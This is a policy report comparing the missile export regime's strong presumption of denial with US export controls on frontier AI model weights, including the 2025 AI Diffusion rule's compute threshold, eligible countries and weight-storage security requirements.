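# The missile regime's strong presumption of denial as a model for controlling frontier AI weights

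## Missile export controls and AI model weights: the basics

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is a voluntary arrangement, begun in 1987, through which 35 states coordinate export controls on missiles and missile technology. Its members have agreed to refuse almost every export of a complete long-range rocket or drone, whatever the stated purpose, and to judge most parts and materials case by case. Should a government treat the export of a frontier AI model's weights as it treats the export of a ballistic missile? A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone with the weights, the model's design and suitable computers can run it.

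In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports of civilian goods with military uses, issued a regulation called the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The regulation warns that advanced AI models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction and could support offensive cyber operations, and that a thief could copy stolen weights and send them anywhere immediately. The founders of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) had a comparable fear about missiles as carriers of nuclear warheads.

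There appears to be no published proposal to copy the MTCR's strictest rule for model weights, so the comparison here is based directly on the two sets of rules. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) is the closest of the published plans for governing AI, but it mentions the MTCR only in a footnote on analogous commitments between states.

### Licenses and supplier arrangements

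An export license is a government's permission to send a controlled item abroad. Governments publish lists of the items that need one. Britain's lists, according to a UK government summary, include the military list, a national control list and lists of dual-use items, which are civilian goods that can also be used in weapons. An exporter of a listed item must apply for a license, and officials then approve the export, attach conditions or refuse.

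Supplier states try to agree on what to control partly because a government that refuses a sale alone may only hand it to a foreign competitor. Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describe four groups of supplier states. The Nuclear Suppliers Group dates from 1975 and the Australia Group, for chemical and biological weapons, from 1985. The MTCR followed in 1987, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, for conventional arms and dual-use goods, in 1996. All four are informal and decide by consensus. Each group's main product is a control list, which many non-members also copy. The lists traditionally apply to every destination, unlike sanctions, which single out one state or buyer.

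### How the MTCR is built

*A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS that argues for loosening the missile rule, recounts the regime's history. Between 1978 and 1980, South Korea, Taiwan and Libya carried out widely noticed missile tests, Iraq tried to buy rocket stages from Italy, and India launched a satellite on its own rocket. On 30 November 1982, the Reagan administration adopted a directive, NSDD-70, that made it American policy to hinder the spread of foreign missiles able to deliver nuclear weapons. The G7 countries began talks the same year, had agreed on the outline by 1985, and quietly announced the regime on 16 April 1987. In 1992, the members extended it to missiles for chemical and biological weapons.

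American officials could have treated missiles like fighter aircraft, which governments sell to friends, but they chose to treat them like the nuclear weapons that missiles might carry. CSIS regards that choice as the key to later quarrels over the regime. This history bears on AI because the missile rule was itself based on an analogy, which people have disputed ever since.

Two documents set out the MTCR's rules. The Guidelines, which the American-made handbook to the MTCR (2017) reprints in full, have eight numbered paragraphs. The technical list, the *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024), runs to 82 pages. Items 1 and 2 form Category I, which covers the most sensitive goods: complete rockets and drones above a certain size, their major subsystems, and the related production facilities, software and technology. Items 3 to 20, except for a few reserved numbers, form Category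 II. Each item has five lettered sections: A for equipment, B for test and production equipment, C for materials, D for software and E for technology.

Neither document is a treaty. The MTCR's published FAQ describes the regime as an informal political understanding that places no legally binding obligations on its members. It has no inspectors and no secretariat, though the French foreign ministry circulates its papers. If one government doubts another's export, the two discuss it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2020) gives the example of the Black Shaheen, a cruise missile that France and Britain sold to the United Arab Emirates. They maintained that its range fell under the MTCR's limit, but American officials calculated the range differently and considered the sale a violation. No body existed to rule on the dispute, and the members later standardized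 how to calculate range.

Under the MTCR's "no-undercut" policy, a member that wants to sell a listed item that another member has already refused to sell must first consult that member. CSIS describes the policy as a duty to refuse the sale as well, but the MTCR's own wording requires only consultation.

The MTCR's restrictions get their legal force from each member's national law. The UK's control list marks every entry that comes from the MTCR with the code [M] (UK government, 2025). A British firm that ships one of these items without a license breaks British law, and British authorities deal with it. The United States goes further than most members. A US statute allows sanctions on foreign countries that export MTCR-restricted items, and the US has used such sanctions against China.

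The MTCR's founding members were Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Russia joined in 1995 and India, the newest member, in 2016. New members need the consent of all existing ones. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's reference page *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)* still gave the total as 35 in April 2026. The MTCR's *Membership* page also names four adherents, Cyprus, Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia, which follow the rules without being members. China applied in the 2000s, but its application stalled because members had doubts about its missile exports. Joining does not entitle a state to missiles from other members, since the Guidelines treat sales to members and non-members alike. The regime still works to some extent. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a yearbook chapter on 2025, records small updates to the lists of all four supplier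 groups despite the war in Ukraine.

### A missile and a component

According to CSIS, the Scud, a Soviet ballistic missile, was the only widespread complete missile above the MTCR's threshold in 1987. The threshold is the ability to carry a 500 kg payload 300 km. The founders based these figures on the weight of a crude nuclear weapon and the shortest range likely to interest a military planner. Scuds therefore fall into Category I, and officials apply what the Guidelines call a strong presumption to deny any application to export one, whatever the buyer's purpose. Exceptions are rare and require binding undertakings from the buyer's government. There are currently no exceptions for exporting a plant that makes Scuds.

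The Annex lists certain accelerometers in Category II. These instruments measure changes in speed, and both missile guidance systems and airliner navigation systems need good ones. Officials consider who wants the instrument and why, what missile and space programs the receiving country has, how much the sale would add to them, what assurances come with it, and whether the item might reach terrorists. They may well approve the sale, but the presumption of denial also applies if the evidence persuades them that the buyer intends the instrument for a missile carrying weapons of mass destruction.

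An item's category does not depend simply on whether it is a complete system or a part, or whether it is military or civilian. Some complete missiles are in Category II because they can fly 300 km but carry less than 500 kg. Satellite launchers are in Category I despite their peaceful uses, and the MTCR explains that their technology is virtually identical to that in a ballistic missile. So the great civilian value of AI models, which the Bureau of Industry and Security stressed in 2025, would not by itself exempt them from a rule that followed this pattern.

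### Weights, open models and hosted access

An AI model is a program that performs a long series of mathematical operations on whatever a user enters. As the Bureau of Industry and Security explains in the same regulation, developers first design the model's architecture, which is the set of operations and their arrangement, and write it into code. At that stage the outputs are close to meaningless. Training then feeds large quantities of data through the program while an algorithm adjusts the weights, the numbers that make some operations count for more than others. The weights are the expensive part to develop. Outsiders can often look up or work out an architecture, which may be much easier than training new weights.

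A frontier AI model is expensive to train, but its weights can be stored as a file. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would take up about 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single large hard drive.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on computers under its control, while the developer of an open-weight model, such as Kimi K3, publishes them for anyone to download. In *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of how far countries without frontier developers depend on foreign models, Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey point out that anyone with enough computing power can run an open-weight model independently of its developer, and that users can train away its safeguards. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) likens open weights to encryption software, which people also copy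 and pass on freely, and contrasts them with centrifuges, which customs officers can find. This is a reason to be cautious about the comparison with missiles, but a weaker one for a closed model while its developer holds the only copies.

Most people who use a closed model do so through hosted access, sending requests over the internet and getting answers back without receiving the weights. Missiles have no good parallel to this, because no one can use a missile while its owner keeps it. Hosted access still gives users much of a model's value and carries some of its danger. According to an article in Just Security, a user in a restricted country could try to get code for a missile guidance system from a hosted American model without obtaining its weights.

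### Some American terms

The United States has gone furthest in applying export controls to AI models. A control list entry is the numbered description that brings an item under control, and the American code for an entry is an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In January 2025, a Bureau of Industry and Security rule created ECCN 4E091 for the weights of the most advanced closed models. The 4 stands for computers. The E stands for technology, as it does in the MTCR's Annex, because the agency classed weights as technology. The entry excluded open-weight models and put no new limits on hosted access. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May, before its main obligations took effect.

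A license exception lets an exporter who meets its conditions ship a listed item without applying for a license, so a rule written to apply worldwide may still exempt much of the trade with allies.

The legal definition of "export", in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, covers any transmission out of the country, including sending a file. It also covers releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which lawyers call a deemed export. According to the Bureau's guidance page *Deemed Exports*, such a release counts as an export to the person's country of nationality, with an exemption for permanent residents. A laboratory that shows controlled chip designs to a researcher on a temporary visa may therefore need a license even though the designs never leave the building. The Commerce Department's order of June 2026, which required Anthropic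 to obtain a license before giving foreign persons two of its models, also covered foreign nationals inside the country.

### How existing lists reach AI models

Outside the American rules, an AI model comes under export control mostly through its connection to some other item. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI has examined the ways this could happen, one of which is through controls on software. The lists cover software specially designed or modified for developing, making or using a controlled item. The MTCR's Annex defines "specially designed" narrowly, as having no other function or use, and a general-purpose chatbot has many. The term "modified" is broader. The Annex has an entry for software modified to coordinate the subsystems of a Category I missile, and a model retrained for that job would seem to fit it, even if it still had other uses.

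The other route is technology, which in these lists means specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product. Brockmann thinks this definition could conceivably cover algorithms, training data and finished models. But the information must be "required" for a listed item to reach its controlled performance, and a basic learning algorithm with many applications will usually fail that test. A model trained on data that an arms maker collected and labelled for one weapon is much easier to classify.

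Publishing software or technology generally removes it from control by either route. The MTCR's Annex does not apply to software or technology in the public domain, which it defines as being available without restrictions on further dissemination. Model weights that anyone may download and share would appear to meet that definition, however capable the model is.

The remaining option is catch-all controls, which let a government require a license for an unlisted item if it may be destined for weapons of mass destruction or their delivery systems, or for a military use in a country under a UN arms embargo. MTCR members have had to keep such controls since 2003. But the controls depend on somebody knowing the end use, and a company that serves a model to millions of customers will often not know it. Enforcement is also hard because transfers of models are almost always intangible, so authorities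 have to rely on audits and digital forensics to detect violations.

Brockmann suggests adding entries to the Wassenaar list for particular sensitive uses of AI, such as facial recognition, and warns that controlling all widely applicable models would seriously disrupt AI development and trade. Neither a narrow entry nor one for frontier weights would be easy to add, because Wassenaar decides by consensus and Russia has been vetoing additions. A growing number of states and the EU have responded by adopting the blocked controls on their own.

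## What a strong presumption of denial requires

The strong presumption of denial comes from one paragraph of the MTCR Guidelines, under which governments should exercise "particular restraint" over Category I transfers "regardless of their purpose".

The words about purpose take away what is usually an exporter's best argument, that the buyer wants the item for something harmless. A space agency that wants a large rocket to launch weather satellites faces the same presumption as an army that wants one for warheads. The MTCR's FAQ calls the presumption "unconditional". Officials still consider the end use, because it is one of the factors they weigh for everything in the Annex, not just for a Category II accelerometer. But a peaceful purpose cannot win approval by itself.

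A seller also cannot avoid the rule by building the item into something larger, because a system that contains a Category I item is itself Category I unless the item cannot be separated, removed or duplicated. If model weights were on such a list, this clause would presumably cover a server or robot shipped with the weights on it, unless the exporter could show that the buyer could not remove or copy them.

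The Guidelines allow Category I transfers "only on rare occasions" but do not specify a number. For any exception, the seller's government must obtain the buyer's binding undertakings and take responsibility for all steps needed to keep the item to its stated use. CSIS points out that this makes the supplier, not the recipient, responsible for verification.

The paragraph leaves the decision to the "sole and sovereign judgement" of the exporting government. Other members can complain about a sale but have no vote on it.

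### What the buyer's government promises

In the undertakings, the recipient must promise to use the item only for the stated purpose, and not to change that use, or modify or replicate the item, without the supplier's prior consent. It must also promise not to pass on the item, or any replica or derivative, without the supplier's consent. The supplier always needs these assurances in binding form for Category I items. For other items in the Annex, it needs assurances only where the transfer could contribute to a delivery system for weapons of mass destruction.

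According to the MTCR, members have also agreed on what to ask for. They should get an end-user statement of the item's use and location, and an explicit assurance that the item will not help anyone develop or produce such delivery systems. Where possible and if they think it necessary, they should also secure the right to inspect the item after delivery. Members get these assurances before they issue a license. An old Commerce Department page for exporters, *Missile Technology Controls*, includes the question of why an export needs government-to-government assurances before the department will issue a license.

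Buyers of American Category I drones must also consult the US government periodically about how they use them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). They may not arm an unarmed drone without American permission.

Promises of this kind are more reliable if someone checks them, and for a long time hardly anyone did. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in *Nonproliferation* (2004) that the State Department issued 786 licenses for cruise missiles, drones and related items between 1998 and 2002, 480 of them with conditions. The department's officials made follow-up visits for four licenses, none of which carried conditions, and reported unfavorable results for three. The Defense Department did not monitor any of the more than 500 cruise missiles it transferred in the same years. British, French and Italian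 officials reported no such visits for their own exports of these items, while South Africa said it made them regularly.

These figures are more than twenty years old, and many of the items were well below the Category I threshold. State Department officials also objected that most of the buyers were well-known users in friendly countries, and that the department had other sources of information, such as intelligence reports. Four visits are too few to show how common misuse was, but they do show that a government can accept responsibility for an end use on paper without checking it. For model weights, the promise about replicas would probably be the weakest, since a buyer needs a factory to copy a missile but only a storage device to copy a file.

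### Missiles for weapons of mass destruction

The same paragraph of the Guidelines contains the presumption that can block a Category II accelerometer because of the buyer's intentions. That presumption also covers any missile, listed or not, if the exporting government judges, on the basis of "all available, persuasive information", that the buyer intends it to deliver weapons of mass destruction. A rocket with a range of 150 km has too short a range for either category, but a member should still presume against selling it to a state that plans to fit it with a chemical warhead.

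The regime has a test of capability and a test of intent, and an item that fails either one faces the same strong presumption of denial. Officials need only the rocket's specifications to apply the capability test, but to apply the intent test they need evidence about the buyer, which a determined buyer will try to hide.

Governments can already use catch-all controls to restrict an unlisted AI model when they learn that a buyer wants it for a weapons program. If they copied the missile regime's Category I, officials would also presume against exporting a model's weights because of what the model can do, even if they knew nothing bad about the buyer.

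### From presumed approval to flat prohibition

The strong presumption of denial is one of the harshest starting points that licensing officials use. The descriptions in this table are plain-language readings, not legal definitions.

| Starting point | What it means for an application | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption of approval | Officials grant the license unless they find a reason not to | Quantum computing items for a close American ally |
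| Case-by-case review | Officials lean neither way and decide on the facts | A Category II accelerometer |
| Presumption of denial | Officials refuse unless the applicant gives them a good reason to approve | The same quantum computing items for China |
| Strong presumption of denial | Officials refuse, with rare exceptions under binding undertakings | A Scud missile |
| Flat prohibition | No application can succeed | A plant that makes Scuds |

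Under its regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews export applications for the same quantum computing goods differently depending on the destination. It presumes approval for groups of mostly allied countries, presumes denial for groups that include China, and reviews applications for everywhere else case by case. If an application fits more than one policy, the most restrictive applies. The regulations also contain a "policy of denial", which is close to a prohibition. This policy covers missile technology for Russia and Belarus, though BIS still reviews exports for civil space cooperation case by case.

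The MTCR's starting points depend mainly on the item, while the American ones depend heavily on the country. A government designing a rule for model weights would have to choose one approach or combine the two.

An ordinary presumption of denial can be weak in practice. The United States put the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019 and then adopted a presumption of denial for many types of exports to it. JD Supra's *BIS Releases Statistics on Export Licenses to Huawei and SMIC* reports that, in one period, officials approved about 69 percent of 169 applications related to Huawei, denied only 2 outright, and neither approved nor denied the remaining 50 or so. The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2023) put the value of the Huawei licenses approved between November 2020 and April 2021 at $61 billion or more. The committee's *BIS Approved More Than $23B Tech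 Licenses* reports that officials denied only 8 percent of license applications for blacklisted companies based in China.

Some of the Huawei applications may have faced an easier standard, since the presumption did not cover every type of export. Even so, a presumption of denial is weak if officials approve two-thirds of applications.

The missile rule long had the opposite reputation. Pranay Vaddi and Ola Craft, who both worked on the National Security Council, describe a "chilling effect" in CSIS's *Revising Missile Controls Is Necessary to Help Allies*. Companies and foreign governments believed that the United States would refuse any Category I export as a matter of policy, so they thought preparing an application would waste money. A count of refusals would therefore understate how strict the rule was. How many exports a presumption stops depends heavily on how officials apply it and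 how exporters expect them to apply it, as well as on its wording.

Moving an item to a milder starting point can change licensing outcomes a lot. In January 2026, the bureau moved Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for exports to China and Macau, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The United States had made a similar change for space launch vehicles a year earlier. An official quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *US Has Removed Big Barrier to Space Launch Vehicle Exports, Official Says* (2025) expected that many exports the bureau had once refused "would easily be approved", but added that approval was not automatic.

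### Whether members are entitled to missiles

They are not, and no member is obliged to supply another.

American practice was stricter still. According to Breaking Defense (2025), the United States barred sales of space launch vehicles until January 2025, even to fellow members, except the other six founders and India. India got its exception in 2005, eleven years before it joined, while Poland, a member since 1998, had none.

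Van Diepen's *Biden Administration Loosens Missile-Related Export Policy* describes an American policy, dating from 1993, of not encouraging military missile programs in member countries unless the United States had supported them before the regime began in 1987. In general, only the French and British strategic missile programs qualified. Van Diepen, a former acting assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation, thinks the Biden administration's January 2025 memorandum went well beyond this policy. In *Biden-Harris Administration Introduces New Guidance for Missile Technology Exports* (2025), the White House promised more flexible, case-by-case review of some Category I exports to "certain partners with strong export control systems", but kept the ban on complete production facilities.

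A group of states that copied these terms for AI would not promise its members access to each other's models. Without that promise, the group could more easily keep the rule strict, but it would have more trouble persuading states to join.

### Transfers that governments have approved

The best-known exception is the American supply to the United Kingdom of Polaris and then Trident missiles, which are launched from submarines and carry nuclear warheads. CSIS explains that the MTCR left room for cooperation under treaties that predated it. Britain had also been a nuclear power for decades, so the missiles did not create a new one. The United States also exempted Arrow, an American-Israeli missile defense program that began before the MTCR, under various safeguards, although Israel is not a member.

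Large drones give a better idea of how officials justify a new transfer. By 2012, according to GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2012), the United States had supplied Britain with Reapers and Italy with Reapers and Predators. Germany and NATO had received Global Hawk airframes under joint drone development projects. Britain received its Reapers, which were armed, in 2006 for NATO's operations in Afghanistan. Italy used its Predators in Iraq to find roadside bombs and weapons caches before national elections.

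State Department officials told GAO that the sales helped the British and Italians operate alongside American forces and made more equipment available to NATO commanders. Other officials said that foreign sales help cover what the US government spends on its own drones and give American manufacturers a reason to invest.

These buyers were all allies, and the governments among them were all MTCR members. The exceptions also stayed rare for some time. Two American manufacturers told GAO that export controls prevented them from meeting foreign demand for more Category I drones.

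The reasons in GAO's account are nearly all about the benefits of the sale. Few address how likely the buyer was to misuse the drones or pass them on, presumably because officials took the reliability of Britain and Italy for granted. That seems reasonable for these two buyers, but it is less helpful as a precedent when officials are unsure about the buyer.

### Can discretion overcome the presumption?

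In *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*, Ford (2020), then an assistant secretary of state, defended a freer use of exceptions. He noted that the Guidelines forbid the transfer of production facilities until further notice but set only a presumption of denial for other Category I items. A presumption that nobody can overcome, he argued, would be a rule. He compared it with the presumption of innocence, since courts could never convict anyone if evidence could not overcome that presumption.

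According to Ford, MTCR members had said little about any cases in which they considered the presumption overcome. Most observers and participants had therefore come to treat it as a prohibition, which Ford calls a "category mistake". Since each government decides for itself, the United States was free to state publicly when it would make exceptions. It announced that it would consider the presumption overcome for drones with a top speed below 800 km per hour and treat them like Category II items.

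The Commerce Department wrote this into its regulations the following January. BIS's *Change to the License Review Policy for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) invoked American "national discretion" over the strong presumption of denial and estimated that the change would add only about twenty applications a year. The presumption still applied to slow drones that a buyer intended for weapons of mass destruction or that might be diverted to that use.

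The main objection, which Van Diepen raised against the January 2025 memorandum but which also applies to Ford's paper, is that other governments have discretion too. If the United States stretches "rare occasions" to suit its friends, it will have a harder time stopping other countries from doing the same for theirs, and some of those friends will be American adversaries. Russia, for example, is a member of the regime and has the same right of sovereign judgment. In a 2018 speech cited by the Congressional Research Service, Van Diepen also warned that looser rules for drones could later make looser rules for conventionally armed ballistic and cruise missiles seem legitimate.

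Ford is right about the text. The Guidelines allow for some exceptions, and even the FAQ that describes the presumption as unconditional permits licenses on rare occasions. His comparison with criminal law is less convincing. A court hears evidence about one defendant, applies a stated standard of proof, and is independent of the prosecutor. Under the 2020 policy, the United States declared the presumption overcome for a whole class of drones before any particular buyer had applied, and the government that made this decision also wanted the sales. It had spent more than two years asking the other members to make much the same change to the rules without getting a consensus.

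Vaddi and Craft make the best case for announcing exceptions in advance. Officials who review applications need to know what would justify an approval, and without guidance they tend to refuse or delay. Published criteria also give allies who want to qualify a reason to improve their export controls. Both points are fair, but a government could publish its criteria and still demand binding undertakings for every sale, without treating a class of items as though it belonged to Category II.

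So governments can have discretion without making the presumption meaningless, as long as they make few exceptions and base each one on facts about a particular buyer. A standing exemption for a class of goods is more like one member changing the control list on its own. A strict rule for model weights could be weakened in the same way. The government of a country with a leading AI company could declare that last year's models, or models below a certain score on some test, no longer justify the presumption. It might well be right about the models, but other governments would have no way to hold it to that judgment.

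### A worked example

Simple arithmetic helps show why a government might adopt a rule of refusal. The example and its numbers are invented for this report.

Suppose that a government has to decide whether to approve an export. If the buyer is honest, the sale brings a benefit *b*. If the buyer diverts the item to a weapons program, the sale causes a harm *H*. Refusing brings neither. Let *p* be the probability of diversion. The expected value of approving is then

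(1 − *p*) × *b* − *p* × *H*

and this is above zero only when

*p* < *b* / (*b* + *H*).

With *b* = 1 and *H* = 99, the limit is 1 percent. Officials who want to do more good than harm should approve if the risk of diversion is half a percent, since the expected gain is 0.5, and refuse if the risk is 5 percent, since approval would have an expected loss of 4.

In principle, officials should estimate the risk for each buyer and compare it with the limit, but people are bad at telling a risk of half a percent from one of 5 percent. Past experience will not help much either. To be 95 percent confident that the risk is below 1 percent, a government would need to see about 300 similar transfers without a diversion, and be sure that it would have noticed any. Category I transfers are far too rare for that, and GAO's findings suggest that for years American agencies would have missed many of the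 problems.

Now suppose that 100 applications arrive. Half of the buyers carry a risk of half a percent and half carry a risk of 5 percent, but officials must investigate to tell them apart, and they classify 80 percent of each group correctly. They will approve 40 of the safer buyers, for an expected gain of 20, and 10 of the riskier ones, for an expected loss of 40. The country ends up 20 worse off than if the officials had refused everybody. To do better than blanket refusal, they would have to classify about 89 percent of the buyers correctly.

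A supplier can also do better than refusing everyone. Suppose that ten of the safer buyers are old allies, whom officials know too well to misjudge. Approving those ten and refusing the other 90 brings an expected gain of 5. This is roughly how a strong presumption of denial should work, and it resembles what the United States did when it sold large drones to Britain and Italy and turned down most other customers. The undertakings can also help by lowering *p*, if the supplier checks that buyers keep them.

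The result depends heavily on the ratio of harm to benefit. If *H* were 9 instead of 99, the limit would rise to 10 percent, and officials have a better chance of recognizing a risk of that size. This is a reason to judge most Category II items case by case. Ford in effect argues that slow drones have a much lower *H* than ballistic missiles. Van Diepen replies that *H* should include the harm done when other governments copy the exception. The example also assumes that a refused buyer can't get something similar from another seller. If the buyer can, refusal prevents less harm and the limit rises.

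Both numbers are in dispute for model weights. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon might have a very large *H*, but unlike a ballistic missile, it may also be useful to millions of honest customers. If *H* stays at 99 and *b* rises to 11, the limit is again 10 percent.

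## The 2025 American rule that presumed denial for model weights

In January 2025, the United States wrote a presumption of denial for model weights into its export regulations. Under the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, companies would have needed a license to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to any country, and officials would have presumed denial for buyers headquartered outside a list of 19 places. *The Parting Blow*, a briefing by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes these as the first export controls on AI models. The government never enforced the rule, but its text shows how officials drafted such a presumption.

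### Which models the rule covered

The rule applied to closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations, which are the individual calculations a computer performs during training. Developers usually estimate the total with a simple formula:

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. The model uses each parameter for about two calculations when it processes a token, and working out how to adjust that parameter takes about four more, which gives the 6. For a model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training text, the total is

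6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26

and the rule would have covered it. With 15 trillion tokens, the same model would have needed only 9 × 10^25 operations and escaped. (If a model uses only part of its network for each token, only the parameters in use count.) To reach 10^26, a developer with 20,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would have to run them for about 145 days.

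According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), another law firm's briefing, the threshold was roughly double the training compute of the most advanced models of the time, so it covered no existing model. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected leading developers to keep multiplying the scale of their largest models every year. If they had tripled it each year, they would have passed the threshold in about eight months.

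The bureau used training compute as a proxy for a model's ability. Researchers broadly agree that, for a given architecture, models trained with more compute perform better. Developers also set a compute budget before training, so they know in advance whether a model will need a license. The count included later training, such as fine-tuning, but not collecting and selecting data. Officials acknowledged that better measures might emerge. They did not control smaller models because their weights were already on computers around the world and foreign developers offered similar models.

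### Published models and the moving floor

The rule did not control published weights. The bureau gave practical reasons for this, separate from the free-speech argument against licensing publication. Small research groups use open-weight models to study safety and defenses against cyberattacks, and small companies have built products on them, including many of the best translation programs. The bureau knew of no published model trained above the threshold, and it judged that for now the benefits outweighed the risks. It also cited a 2024 report by the NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, which advised the government to monitor open-weight models and keep the option of restricting them later.

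A company could also train a published model further and keep the new weights private without making them subject to the controls, as long as the extra training stayed under a limit. In its explanation, the bureau gives the limit as the higher of 2 × 10^25 operations and 25 percent of the training operations, though Perkins Coie gives the first figure as 2.5 × 10^25.

The rule also exempted from licensing any closed model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best published model on widely used benchmarks. The Department of Energy and the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested models, were to advise on that number. An exporter could classify its own model or ask the bureau to do it. If matching the best published model took 3 × 10^26 operations, the effective threshold would have risen to that level, and a company could have exported a closed model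 trained with 2 × 10^26 operations without a license.

The bureau reasoned that nobody would divert a closed model when a better one was free to download. That reasoning is sensible, but the wording does not quite match it, because the rule is written in terms of training operations rather than ability. An inefficiently trained model could be weaker than the best published model and still be above the floor. Better training methods would make this more common, since they reduce the compute needed to match a given model.

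The floor also gave foreign developers some influence over how far American controls reached. If the bureau had been enforcing the rule when Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, officials would have had to work out how much compute was needed to match that model, and might then have had to lift controls on some American models. The missile regime's threshold, by contrast, stays the same even if a country outside the regime sells missiles that exceed it.

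### Who could receive the weights

The 19 places were Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The bureau picked them because their governments had taken measures against diversion and because it expected firms there to use advanced AI in ways that served shared security interests.

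In one passage, the bureau wrote that it would presume denial for every application involving these weights. But the operative text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, applied the presumption only to end users that were headquartered outside the listed places or whose ultimate parent company was. In its explanation of the rule, the bureau said it would presume approval for applications from inside those places.

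Many companies from the listed places would not have needed to apply for a license. An exception let them receive controlled weights if they stored the weights securely. It applied in every country except Macau and more than twenty others, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

The nationality of a recipient's owners therefore mattered more than the recipient's location. An American developer could have put its weights in its own data center in Warsaw without a license, if the building met the security conditions. To give the same weights to a Polish bank, it would have needed a license and faced a presumption of denial, even if the bank had wanted them for its Berlin office. An application involving a Chinese military supplier would have faced the same presumption, although officials might well have treated the two differently.

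Letting a foreign engineer in San Francisco handle the weights would normally have been a deemed export. The bureau exempted permanent regular employees of any nationality if their company had its headquarters in one of the listed places. Without this exemption, the leading American laboratories would have needed licenses for many of their own researchers.

### Conditions for storing weights

The license exception came with three sets of security requirements, which AGORA reproduces in full.

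The first concerned the data center. It had to meet a demanding federal standard for cloud services, and an accredited outside assessor had to certify this every year. Server rooms could have no windows. The site needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time.

Under the second set, the company had to keep the weights on devices not shared with other organizations and limit how much data could leave through every connection to those devices. If a connection was fast enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, the company could offer access only through a narrow, carefully reviewed interface, such as one that answers users' questions. For a model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each, that threshold is about 63 kilobytes a second, slower than most home internet connections.

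The third set covered people. The company had to vet anyone with unescorted access, exclude people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China or the other restricted countries, and run a program to detect insider threats.

These were precautions against theft. They did not restrict what an eligible company could do with the model, apart from the general American bans on certain end uses and end users.

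### Foreign-trained models and cloud providers

A developer outside the United States could also have needed an American license. The rule covered controlled weights trained abroad if the developer had used advanced chips or servers that were themselves subject to American export rules. Legally, the bureau treated this equipment as a major component of a plant and the weights as the plant's product. A company in Abu Dhabi that trained a large enough closed model on such chips would have needed a license to send the weights to a customer in Riyadh, even if it had then trained the model further on other equipment.

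The law firm Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) calls the scope of this provision "breathtaking". Since most advanced chips depend on some American technology, it would have covered nearly all closed models of that size. But the firm argued that the bureau had been extending its rules on foreign-made goods faster than it could enforce them abroad, and doubted that foreign developers would learn of the provision or comply with it. The MTCR avoids this problem by leaving each government to license its own exports.

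The bureau added a "red flag" to its guidance for companies that rent out computing power. It applied when a provider was helping to train a controlled model for a customer headquartered outside the listed places. The provider should ask whether the customer meant to export the weights and, if so, apply for a license or tell the customer to get one. If the customer then exported without a license, the provider might have aided and abetted a violation. The guidance therefore made the companies best placed to notice foreign-owned training projects partly responsible for finding them.

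### Why the government presumed denial

The Bureau of Industry and Security gave two connected reasons for the presumption. First, a single diversion could do extreme harm, since a terrorist group that obtained a model's weights might keep the model's full abilities permanently. Second, diversion was more likely than with most goods, because weights are easy to copy, and their spread would be hard to stop after the first leak. In the worked example above, the first reason increases *H*, the harm from diversion, and the second increases *p*, its probability.

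Officials also thought that withholding the weights would work, because a rival without them could not use the model and would need thousands of advanced chips to train its own. The bureau hoped that a staged release would give governments time to understand each generation of models before its weights spread.

The bureau's argument for presuming denial, rather than just requiring a license, is less persuasive. It wrote that it had to check every applicant's security and the risk of diversion, and that the presumption would ensure a consistent level of scrutiny. But officials could also have checked every applicant under case-by-case review. A presumption of denial makes a difference only if officials refuse applicants they are still unsure about, and the rule did not specify what evidence would have satisfied them.

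### Comparison with Category I

| | MTCR Category I | 2025 weights rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who is refused | Almost every foreign buyer | Presumptively, buyers with headquarters outside 19 places |
| Does purpose matter? | A peaceful purpose cannot win approval by itself | The presumption did not depend on purpose |
| Are allies exempt? | No | Many were, if they stored the weights securely |
| Who guarantees the end use? | The supplier's government, with binding undertakings from the buyer's government | Nobody under the license exception, though companies had to guarantee secure storage |

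The two rules are most alike in presuming denial whatever the buyer's purpose. A Brazilian hospital that wanted a model's weights for cancer research would have faced the same presumption as any other Brazilian buyer, much as a space agency faces the missile regime's presumption when it applies to import a large rocket.

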